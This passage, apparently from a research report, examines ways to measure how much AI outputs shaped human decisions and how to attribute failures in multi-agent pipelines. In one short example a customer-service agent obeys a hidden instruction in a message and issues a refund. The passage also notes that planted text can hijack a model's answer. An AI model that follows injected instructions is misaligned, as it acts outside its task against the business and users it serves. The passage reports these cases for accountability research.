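A second experiment gave 30 less accurate students two classifiers that were equally good at telling the items apart but had different thresholds. One was the accurate classifier from before. The other turned red so readily that it caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of good ones. With the first classifier, the predicted human share was 12% and the measured share was 43%, close to the earlier gap. With the second, the shares were 73% and 85%, which shows that a system's influence depends on where its designers set the threshold as well as on its underlying ability. Even with the second classifier, the students missed useful information because they put too little trust in the green square, which was right 99% of the time.

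Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. However, the measured share was higher than predicted in five of the six conditions, by as much as 34 percentage points. The model is good at ranking arrangements by how much the human contributes, but much less reliable at estimating the contribution itself.

### A single past decision

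An inquiry usually concerns a single decision, which has no entropy to calculate. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) start with the case of UBS, a Swiss bank that in 2011 reported losses of over $2 billion from a trader's unauthorised deals. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk systems, and its chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. Because fraud detectors produce many false alarms, Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning that turns out to be correct.

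They propose two measures. The first is the human's share of the information. It compares the probabilities implied by the system's output alone, by the human's own observation alone, and by both together:

share = D(both, system) / [D(both, system) + D(both, human)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For distributions P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, it is:

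D(P,Q) = √[ ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ]

The human's share is large if the combined estimate is close to what the human's observation implied and far from what the system's output implied.

In the paper's example, 20% of items are signals that call for action. The system detects 69% of signals and raises a false alarm for 7% of other items. For one item, it raises an alert, which alone implies a 72% chance of a signal. The human's observation of that item is about 29 times more probable if there is no signal, and alone implies a 1% chance of one. Together, the alert and the observation imply an 8% chance. The distance from this combined estimate to the system's is 0.58, and to the human's 0.16, so the human's share is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.16), or 79% when calculated from the unrounded distances.

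The second measure is how reasonable the action was. A correct decision is worth 10, a false alarm −10 and a missed signal −20. At an 8% chance of a signal, acting on the alert has an expected value of 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4, while rejecting it has an expected value of −0.08 × 20 + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6. The score is e raised to the value of the chosen action, divided by e raised to the value of the best one, so rejecting scores 1 and acting scores almost 0. The human rejected the alert and missed a real signal, but the decision was still fully reasonable, because someone who rejects such alerts should expect to be wrong 8% of the time.

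We can also apply the first measure to the commander in the worked example. The flag alone implies a 40% probability that the building is military, the analyst's report and the intercept together imply 57.1%, and all three imply 88.9%. The flag's share is 41%, almost the same as its 42% share of the log-odds. The two methods give different results when sources conflict. In the alert example, where the human and the system pushed the probability in opposite directions, the log-odds method would assign about 320% of the change to the human and −220% to the system. The distance-based share always stays between 0 and 100%.

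Both measures have a weakness that matters in a real inquiry. The information share measures how much weight an ideal reasoner would have given the human's observation, so it would still be 79% if the operator had never noticed the alert.

The reasonableness score depends on the units of the payoffs. Dividing every payoff by ten leaves the operator's preferences unchanged but raises the score for acting on the alert from about one ten-millionth to 0.20. The ranking of the actions is sound, but a score between 0 and 1 means little unless someone can justify the payoff scale.

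### Dependence without influence

A deeper problem with the entropy measure is that it detects dependence rather than causation. Suppose an accurate student in the first experiment had covered up the square and judged every item alone. The accurate classifier would have had no influence, so the student's share should be 100%. But both would have been right about 87% of the time, so they would often have agreed, and the formula would give the student only about 77% and the classifier the other 23%. The student's measured share for this pairing was 60%, so more than half of the 40% credited to the classifier could have arisen without any influence.

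The error grows with accuracy, so two highly accurate judges who never communicate would look as if one were copying the other. If the student and the classifier were each right 99% of the time, the student's measured share would be about 15%, and at 99.9% it would be about 2%.

The model can also overstate the human's share. It assumes that nothing inside the combined system adds noise, so it attributes to the human all the variation that the system's output doesn't explain. For example, an operator who clicks at random would have a share of 100%.

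Filtering can also distort the result. Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 buildings, and a reviewer sees only those 100 and approves 95. The system's output is the same for every building in the reviewer's records, so it explains none of the variation in the reviewer's decisions, and the reviewer's share comes out at 100%. If we include the 900 buildings the system screened out, the reviewer's share falls to about 6%.

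A causal version of the measure has to change the input. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) treats each arrow in a causal diagram as a channel. An arrow's strength is how far the overall distribution shifts when the channel is cut and the receiving end instead gets random values drawn from the input's usual distribution. If a student never looks at the square, cutting the channel would change nothing, so the classifier's influence would correctly be zero.

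*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) separates the information a source generates from the information it passes on. This would help in the case of the analyst who wrote a report only after seeing the classifier's flag, since part of the report's contribution came from the classifier.

Researchers who study reliance on AI advice face the same problem. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that we can't separate true reliance from what would have happened anyway unless we know the person's judgment both before and after the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly criticizes measures that count every agreement with an AI as reliance. A system could collect the earlier judgment by asking users for their view before showing its own.

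Even as a measure of dependence, ResQu assumes that the human, the system and the mix of cases don't change over time, and that a long enough record is representative. These assumptions fail when a targeting staff gets new software and grows tired during a campaign. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times and checking whether the result stabilizes.

The measures for single events avoid this requirement but need the system's error rates. If the false-alarm rate in the alert example had been 21% rather than 7%, the human's share of the information would have been about 88%. ResQu's examples concern choices between a few options. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) develops a different measure for agents moving through a shared space, where actions vary continuously.

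### More than two sources

ResQu divides a decision between a human and an automated system. If an intercept or another analyst's report changed the commander's mind, the effect would count as part of the human's share. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, could separate these sources. It divides the information that several sources carry about a target, here the decision, into three kinds:

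- Unique information comes from one source only.
- Shared information is available from any of several sources.
- Joint information appears only when someone combines the sources.

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last two with a pair of letters. If both letters contain the same plain message, the information is shared. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is joint, because neither letter reveals anything alone.

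The difficulty is that the ordinary mathematics of information does not determine the sizes of the parts. Suppose a commander strikes only when a classifier and an analyst both identify a building as military, and each does so half the time, independently of the other. The decision has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and each source alone provides 0.31 bits about it. That gives three equations with four unknowns:

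- shared + unique to the classifier = 0.31
- shared + unique to the analyst = 0.31
- shared + both unique parts + joint = 0.81

A common rule sets the shared part equal to the smaller of the two sources' individual contributions. This gives a solution with 0.31 bits shared, nothing unique and 0.50 bits joint. A rule that independent sources share nothing gives another solution, with 0.31 bits unique to each source and 0.19 bits joint. The classifier's unique contribution is therefore zero or 0.31 bits, depending on how the shared part is defined.

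Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed approaches and report no consensus on which is best. Some of the properties that researchers want are incompatible, so no definition can have them all. The method also shares ResQu's main limitation, which is that it can't distinguish between different mechanisms that produce the same statistics.

The number of terms is also a practical obstacle. Two sources give four terms, three give 18 and four give 166. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call the full calculation intractable for six or more sources. They suggest calculating only the terms of interest, or analyzing small groups of sources and combining the results. For an inquiry into one AI output, a simpler option is to treat that output as one source and all the other sources combined as the second, though this doesn't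 show which of them the output overlapped with.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) applied the method to people working with AI. In 3,038 trials, 343 people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after talking to GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. The two sources were whether the person's first answer was right and whether the AI usually answered that question correctly alone. The target was whether the final answer was right. To trace influence, the target would instead be the answer the person chose, right or wrong.

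The joint part was positive, but that alone doesn't show good teamwork, because people who switched at random between their own answer and the AI's would also produce a positive joint part. Riedl and Weidmann therefore looked at the 1,395 trials in which only one of the two sources was right. They added the rate at which people kept a correct first answer to the rate at which they switched to a correct AI answer. For people who couldn't tell which source was right, the two rates would add to 1. The total was 1.47, so people used some judgment about when to switch.

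The AI's unique part was zero, but Riedl and Weidmann explain that this does not mean the AI contributed nothing. They had recorded only whether the AI could usually answer the question, which left out most of what it told the person. The AI's information also reached the final answer only through the person's decision to keep or change their first answer, so the method counted it elsewhere, mainly in the joint part. If people had copied the AI's answers, its unique part would have been large and theirs zero. When users instead weigh a system's output against their own judgment, the method may count much of the system's influence outside its unique part, so an inquiry that looked only at that part could wrongly conclude that the system had no influence.

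## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Experiments can distinguish following an AI's advice from already agreeing with it, because the researcher controls who sees the AI's output and when. Some experiments compare each person's judgement before and after the advice. Others show the output in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest.

### Judging twice

Psychologists call the before-and-after design a judge-advisor system. In the version that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses, a person makes a prediction, sees the AI's prediction and explanation, and then makes a final decision. If the judgement is a number, researchers usually score the shift as the weight of advice:

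weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose an analyst puts the probability that a building is military at 50%, sees an AI estimate of 90%, and settles on 70%. The analyst has moved 20 points out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The scale runs from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely.

The measure works poorly when the advice is close to the first judgement. An analyst who starts at 88%, sees advice of 90% and ends at 94% scores 3. If the advice matches the first judgement exactly, there is no score, even if the agreement convinced the analyst to act. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) deals with this by dropping cases where the advice and first judgement differ by less than five units and limiting the remaining scores to between 0 and 1.

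In the same experiment, forecasters gave each AI adviser less weight when they also saw a second one. With one AI on screen, the estimated weight on its forecast was 0.65 for what the paper calls enterprise AI and 0.55 for personal AI. With both on screen, the weights fell to 0.37 and 0.28, and the remaining 0.35 was on the forecaster's own first view. A weight measured with a single adviser could therefore greatly overstate that adviser's influence on a decision that draws on many sources.

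Judging twice also changes the task. People sometimes revise an answer just because they see the question again, so the experiment needs a group that judges twice without advice. Stating a first answer may instead make people defend it. In ordinary work, people often see the AI's output before they have formed any view.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which investors chose a pension portfolio. Their average weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from where they started, was 0.41, or 0.51 without the 77 people who changed nothing. The researchers had also assigned different recommended portfolios at random, and the average portfolios of the two groups ended up about 37% as far apart as the recommendations. This second figure measures how much the result changes when the advice changes, so it is the one needed to estimate what would have happened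 if the AI had recommended something else.

### A judge with and without a risk score

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effect of withholding a score in real court cases. At a first hearing, the judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score three risks: that the person will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores and some local policy choices into a recommendation.

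In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyse interim data from the trial, which they ran with the statistician Kosuke Imai. The tool produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in only about half of them, chosen at random. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

| | Recommendation withheld (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
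|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the judge the tool's recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation, so the agreement rate of about three in four in the second column overstates how often the judge followed it.

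The last row does not show even that effect. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, because the judge demanded it more often when the tool recommended it and less often when the tool did not. The recommendation seems to have changed who had to pay rather than how many did. Comparing only the totals before and after a court adopted the tool would not have revealed this.

It is harder to establish whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: signature bonds for people who then break the rules, and cash bail for people who would have followed the rules on a signature bond. The second number is unknown, but it equals the total number of people who would have followed the rules on a signature bond, minus the number who received one and did follow them.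 Random assignment makes that unknown total the same, on average, in both groups. The total therefore cancels out when we subtract one group's error rate from the other's, so we can find the difference between the rates without knowing either rate.

That difference was close to zero, so the recommendation did not detectably improve the judge's decisions. Always following the tool would generally have been worse, mainly because it would have meant imposing unnecessary bail more often. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and similarly concludes that AI aids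 have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Random assignment matters because real systems often have a reason for giving no advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) lists some, including the AI's uncertainty and the difficulty of the task. If a system gives advice only in easy cases, comparing advised and unadvised decisions mostly measures how easy the cases were. In that paper's experiment, the AI therefore gave no advice on two of the eight tasks, chosen at random. Accidents occasionally provide a similar comparison, as when a fault gave child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wrong risk scores.

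### Friend or enemy aircraft

Research on national-security decisions has concentrated on automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a system that deserves more trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both errors among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

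Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After each answer, most saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right and whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

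People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew the least about AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice question wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. An AI output's influence therefore depends partly on who reads it, so an average for all users may not apply to a particular officer.

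The 23% isn't a clean measure of the advice's influence. People in the control condition had no chance to change their answers, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would have switched after a second look alone. Comparisons between kinds of adviser avoid this problem, because everyone who received advice also got a second look.

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeats the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice only, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as AI knowledge and practice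 scores.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their resistance. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But its totals, 1,592 trials for civilians and 516 for cadets, are close to the 1,560 and 524 expected from the design if every easy trial with AI advice were counted. The 45% therefore seems to include trials in which people kept a correct answer after the AI had confirmed it.

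The lower error rate among cadets is encouraging, but military training may not have caused it. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and cadets may differ from civilians in other ways. The cadets were also students, and no lives were at stake. The design could not test what happens when a system fails to give a warning, because every participant who could change an answer had received a recommendation.

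### Doctors who weigh AI advice against other evidence

Experiments on doctors are closer to real work because the participants are practising professionals with case evidence in front of them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

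Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. According to the review, these figures shouldn't be applied directly to clinics, because the researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong. Even so, the experiment shows that a wrong suggestion can still sway radiologists who have years of expertise and a clear view of the original image.

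Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied an assistant that displays its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, saw the assistant's answer and citations, rated whether each citation supported the answer, and could then revise their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 initial answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong ones and abandoned 23 right ones.

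The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. When the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The samples are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, an investigator who has the AI's answer but not the citations shown beside it could be missing much of what persuaded the physician.

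Trials that give a language model to some doctors and not to others have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to a model made little difference. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, among the 50 doctors in that trial, the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, although the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second.

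AI advice can influence people's answers and still leave their average score about the same, because corrected errors and new ones can cancel out. In the dermatology study, 133 of the 736 answers, or 18%, changed from wrong to right or the reverse. If those changes had been evenly split between the two directions, accuracy would have stayed the same.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written after real consultations by doctors who had received an AI report beforehand and by doctors who had not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart. The paper treats this as compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the AI's text. It is weaker evidence about whether the reports influenced their decisions, because a report could change a few important diagnoses without making the notes look different overall. The result also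 suggests that an investigator may not be able to tell from a doctor's notes whether the doctor had seen an AI report.

### Can people say what moved them?

Investigators usually interview the people who made a decision, and the obvious question is how much the AI affected it. Psychologists have long doubted that people can answer questions like this. In their review *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a cause, people name something that seems plausible, so their answers are correct only when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

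In one experiment from the review, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Participants who believed they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the position they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one. Similarly, an officer who changed an assessment after seeing an AI's output might sincerely tell an inquiry that they had held the new view from the start.

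Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never clearly defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the supporting experiments used unsuitable statistics. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is a strong challenge to Nisbett and Wilson's view. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as size or quality of plot. They then stated how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these statements with the weights that best explained the choices.

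The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The decision scientists the researchers surveyed had predicted only 0.44 for homes. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than did observers who had seen all their choices and could earn a bonus for accuracy. This suggests participants weren't just inferring their weights from their choices.

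These results justify more confidence in interviews than Nisbett and Wilson would allow, but the conditions were favourable. The features were clearly labelled, participants were questioned straight after choosing, and they had been asked to notice how they were making their choices. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and it was not predicted by any of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured or by participants' own ratings of how insightful they were.

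Tests with AI advice are rarer. In the product-review experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants ranked the AI summary and the customer reviews by how helpful each had been. In about two-thirds of cases, the source they ranked higher was the one that had moved them more. In about 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had moved them more, while the reverse happened in only about 5%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and "helpful" doesn't mean quite the same as "influential", since a shopper could reasonably call a summary unhelpful and still admit that it had changed their mind.

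Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked about influence more directly. They had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's background and values, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Participants who heard tailored arguments also reported feeling more influenced, but their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and intelligence were not detectably higher. Asking only whether they trusted the AI would therefore have missed the effect.

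What people say about how much they rely on an AI is only a rough guide to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, found that people who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". It may therefore be more useful to ask people what they opened and checked than how much they trusted the AI, and access logs can sometimes confirm their answers.

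The evidence supports using interviews to learn which sources a person consciously weighed, but it gives less reason to trust their account of influences that are hard to notice, such as the order in which information appeared or an item that a filter removed. A sincere statement that "the AI made no difference" is weak evidence by itself, especially if the person read the AI's output first. Participants in these experiments also had no reason to fear punishment, whereas a commander under investigation may have a motive to blame the software or to deny relying on it.

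### From an average to one decision

Even a perfect trial measures only an average effect over many decisions. Suppose the Dane County tool recommended cash bail for a particular person, and the judge saw the recommendation and imposed cash bail. The average doesn't show whether the judge would have imposed it without the recommendation.

In cases like this, the judge imposed bail 51.6% of the time with the recommendation and 43.3% without it. If seeing a recommendation for bail never made the judge less likely to impose it, then of every 51.6 bail decisions made with the recommendation, 43.3 would have happened anyway, and the recommendation made the difference in the other 8.3, or 16%.

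The trial can't confirm that assumption. A judge who distrusts the tool might react against it in some cases, and in the trial's totals those cases would offset others in which it persuaded the judge. At the extreme, the 43.3% who would have faced bail without the recommendation would all be among the 48.4% who avoided bail with it. The recommendation would then have been decisive in every bail decision made with it. The trial's results are therefore compatible with any probability from 16% to 100% that the recommendation was decisive for this person, even before allowing for sampling error.

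The top of that range is implausible, but a larger trial of the same kind would not rule it out, because it would measure the two rates more precisely without showing which individual decisions had changed. Information about the case could narrow the range, for example if the judge had written down a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. Without such a record, the direct test would be to repeat the hearing without the recommendation, before a judge who remembered nothing of the first one.

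## Experiments that remove an input or rerun an AI pipeline

Unlike a judge, a language model can be rerun on the same case with no memory of the first run. An investigator can therefore remove one item and run the model again. This method, called ablation, applies the but-for test almost literally, by checking whether the output would have been different without that item. It only tests the model's output, though, and the person who read that output may have decided on other grounds.

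### Removing inputs from one model

Suppose a language model reads 98 sentences of reporting and writes that a building is military. The simplest ablation, called leave-one-out, deletes one sentence at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. This takes 98 extra runs and misses overdetermination. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one changes nothing because the other remains.

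Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead delete many sentences at once. They call the task context attribution, and their method has four steps:

1. Pick a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Give the model only those sentences and calculate how probable the original answer now is, word for word. The model does not have to write a new answer.
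3. Repeat this with other random subsets, 32 times in their main example.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from the list of sentences kept.

The formula is:

ln[p/(1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₉₈v₉₈

Here p is the probability of the original answer, b is a constant, each v is 1 if its sentence was kept and 0 if it was deleted, and each weight w is that sentence's influence. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the scale on which the effects of the commander's sources add. If a model combined those four sources as in the worked example, the formula would fit perfectly, and the flag's weight would be ln 6, or 1.79.

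Thirty-two runs are too few to determine 98 separate weights. ContextCite therefore uses the fitting method LASSO, which sets most weights to zero and keeps only those the data strongly support. This works when only a few sentences matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was usually true of news summaries and answers to factual questions. It would probably work less well for an intelligence assessment built from dozens of weak indicators.

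The ContextCite paper tests the weights by measuring how far the answer's probability falls when the top-ranked sentences are deleted, and how well the weights predict the effect of new random deletions. On two small open models, ContextCite with 32 runs did at least as well as leave-one-out and as methods based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. When the context included planted text designed to hijack the model's answer, ContextCite ranked that text first more than 95% of the time, but this is an easy case because a single source dominates.

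The weights may not show whether sources duplicate or depend on each other. Suppose either of two sentences raises the log-odds by 4, and having both adds nothing more. Now suppose one sentence gives a vehicle's number plate and the other links that plate to an army unit, so they raise the log-odds by 4 together but have no effect alone. With random deletions, an ordinary linear fit gives every sentence a weight of 2 in both cases. Deleting only one sentence distinguishes the cases, because the log-odds stay the same in the first and fall by 4 in the second. An investigator should therefore follow the random deletions with single deletions of the top-ranked items.

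Later methods need less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out with approximations, such as using a smaller model to discard unimportant text, but loses some accuracy. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) predicts the effect of deletions from attention weights, the numbers that set how much a model draws on each earlier word. Averaging these weights works for some models but badly for others, so the paper's method, AT2, learns which parts of the attention mechanism to rely on. Training takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, or analysing 2,000 answers with 32 deletions each. After that, analysing an answer takes less than half the time of a single run, with accuracy comparable to using many deletions.

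That saving matters for a company that wants to monitor every answer. An inquiry into one strike can rerun the pipeline hundreds of times, and should do that instead of predicting the results.

### What to put in place of the deleted item

Deleting text is only one baseline. It also shortens the input and can leave the remaining text hard to follow, and either effect might change the answer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe four other changes an experimenter can make to what a model has read: correcting an error, inserting one, substituting neutral text of the same length, and keeping the words but changing who appears to have written them.

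The label showing where an item came from can have a large effect on how a model treats it. In one experiment, researchers moved a false claim from the model's own earlier reasoning into a message from a user, a tool or a memory store, without changing the wording. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. An item's influence on the combined picture may therefore depend on its label as well as its content, so an investigator who reruns a model needs the exact original labels.

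ContextCite tracks the probability of the original wording, which can fall just because the model would phrase the same conclusion differently. For a decision about a building, it is better to track only the word that gave the verdict, which the method allows.

### Citations and stated reasons

The citations that many AI systems show beside their answers may not reflect what influenced the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish corroborative sources, which support a statement, from contributive sources, which caused the model to write it. Developers usually train and test citations for support. Some systems add citations after the answer is written, by having a second model search for passages that fit it. These citations can be accurate and useful to a reader, but they don't show how the first model produced the answer.

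A source can cause a claim without supporting it, and the reverse also happens. If a model misreads a sentence about a disused barracks and writes that soldiers live there, the sentence caused the claim, but no source supports it. If a model answers from what it learned in training and then cites a suitable report, the report supports the claim but had no effect on it, so deleting the report would leave the answer as probable as before.

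Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked a model to check its own answers. It was substantially better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw only the sentences that had most influenced each answer than when it saw the whole text. An investigator could likewise check whether claims match the sentences that most influenced them, to find claims that rest on a misreading.

Citations can also sway the reader, as the dermatology experiment suggested, whether or not they influenced the model. An inquiry should examine the two effects separately.

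Some models write out intermediate "thoughts" before they answer, and these need the same test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to estimate which sentences in those thoughts affected the final response. If removing a reason doesn't change the answer, that reason probably had little effect, although the answer could also stay the same because another sentence gives the same reason.

AT2's training ablations remove a source's influence without changing the input text. A mask stops every layer of the model from attending to the chosen words. More targeted edits change particular activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. If changing the activations that represent "barracks" changes the verdict, the model was using that information. Finding the information in the activations would not show that the model used it. Such edits require access to the model's internals, which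 companies that sell a model through an online service rarely give.

### Finding the faulty step in a pipeline

Many AI products now chain several agents. An agent is a language model with a role, such as searching, writing code or checking, and often a set of tools. Each agent reads what earlier ones wrote, so an error can pass through several agents before anyone sees its effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The harmful act is issuing the refund, but the agent decided on it one step earlier.

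Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the benchmark's original results, in which a language model that read the logs identified the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases but the right step in only about 13%. Finding the agent is easier because a run has few agents and many steps, and a model that picks the wrong step may still identify the right agent.

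Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on runs from the same benchmark. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
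| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the best and worst step scores on long runs differ by four runs. That gap is too small to rank the models clearly, though scores have clearly improved since 2025. Even the best model picked the wrong step in most of the long runs, which most resemble a large organisation's work.

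*AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on failures that were labelled by replaying runs and inserting faults. On the Who&When benchmark, it beat much larger general models of its time by up to 18%.

### Two definitions of the guilty step

These scores depend on what counts as the right answer, and researchers use two definitions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, look for the earliest action whose correction would reverse the failure. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. A short example shows how the definitions can select different agents:

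1. A database agent retrieves an outdated entry that lists a school as a barracks.
2. A summary agent repeats the entry.
3. A checking agent, whose job is to compare entries with recent images, approves it without opening the images.
4. A list agent adds the building to a target list and sends the list out.

The database agent meets the first definition because correcting its entry would have kept the school off the list and no earlier step went wrong. But the run could still have succeeded after steps 1 and 2, because the checking agent might have caught the mistake. The run lost its last real chance of success at step 3, so the checking agent meets the second definition.

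Both agents pass the but-for test, because the school would have stayed off the list if either had done its job. The definitions differ only in which of the two agents they identify, but an inquiry can report both that the error began at step 1 and that the safeguard failed at step 3. The repairs also differ, since correcting the entry protects one school and fixing the check could protect others.

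"Inevitable" also needs interpretation. Because the list agent might have noticed the error by luck, failure was not strictly inevitable until the list went out. Chen and colleagues avoid this result by considering each agent's role and holding a verifier responsible if it was supposed to catch the mistake. Halpern treats the 99 doctors who were not assigned to Billy in a similar way. The definition looks purely causal, but applying it this way requires a judgment about who ought to have acted.

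The first definition has trouble with overdetermination. If two separate errors would each have put the school on the list, correcting only one doesn't reverse the failure. When no single correction reverses a failure, Wang, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would reduce it most, but here neither correction alone would reduce it at all.

### How far experts agree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failure can be blamed on a single step. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs. Three experts with at least five years' experience in AI independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, gave a reason, and described what the agent should have done.

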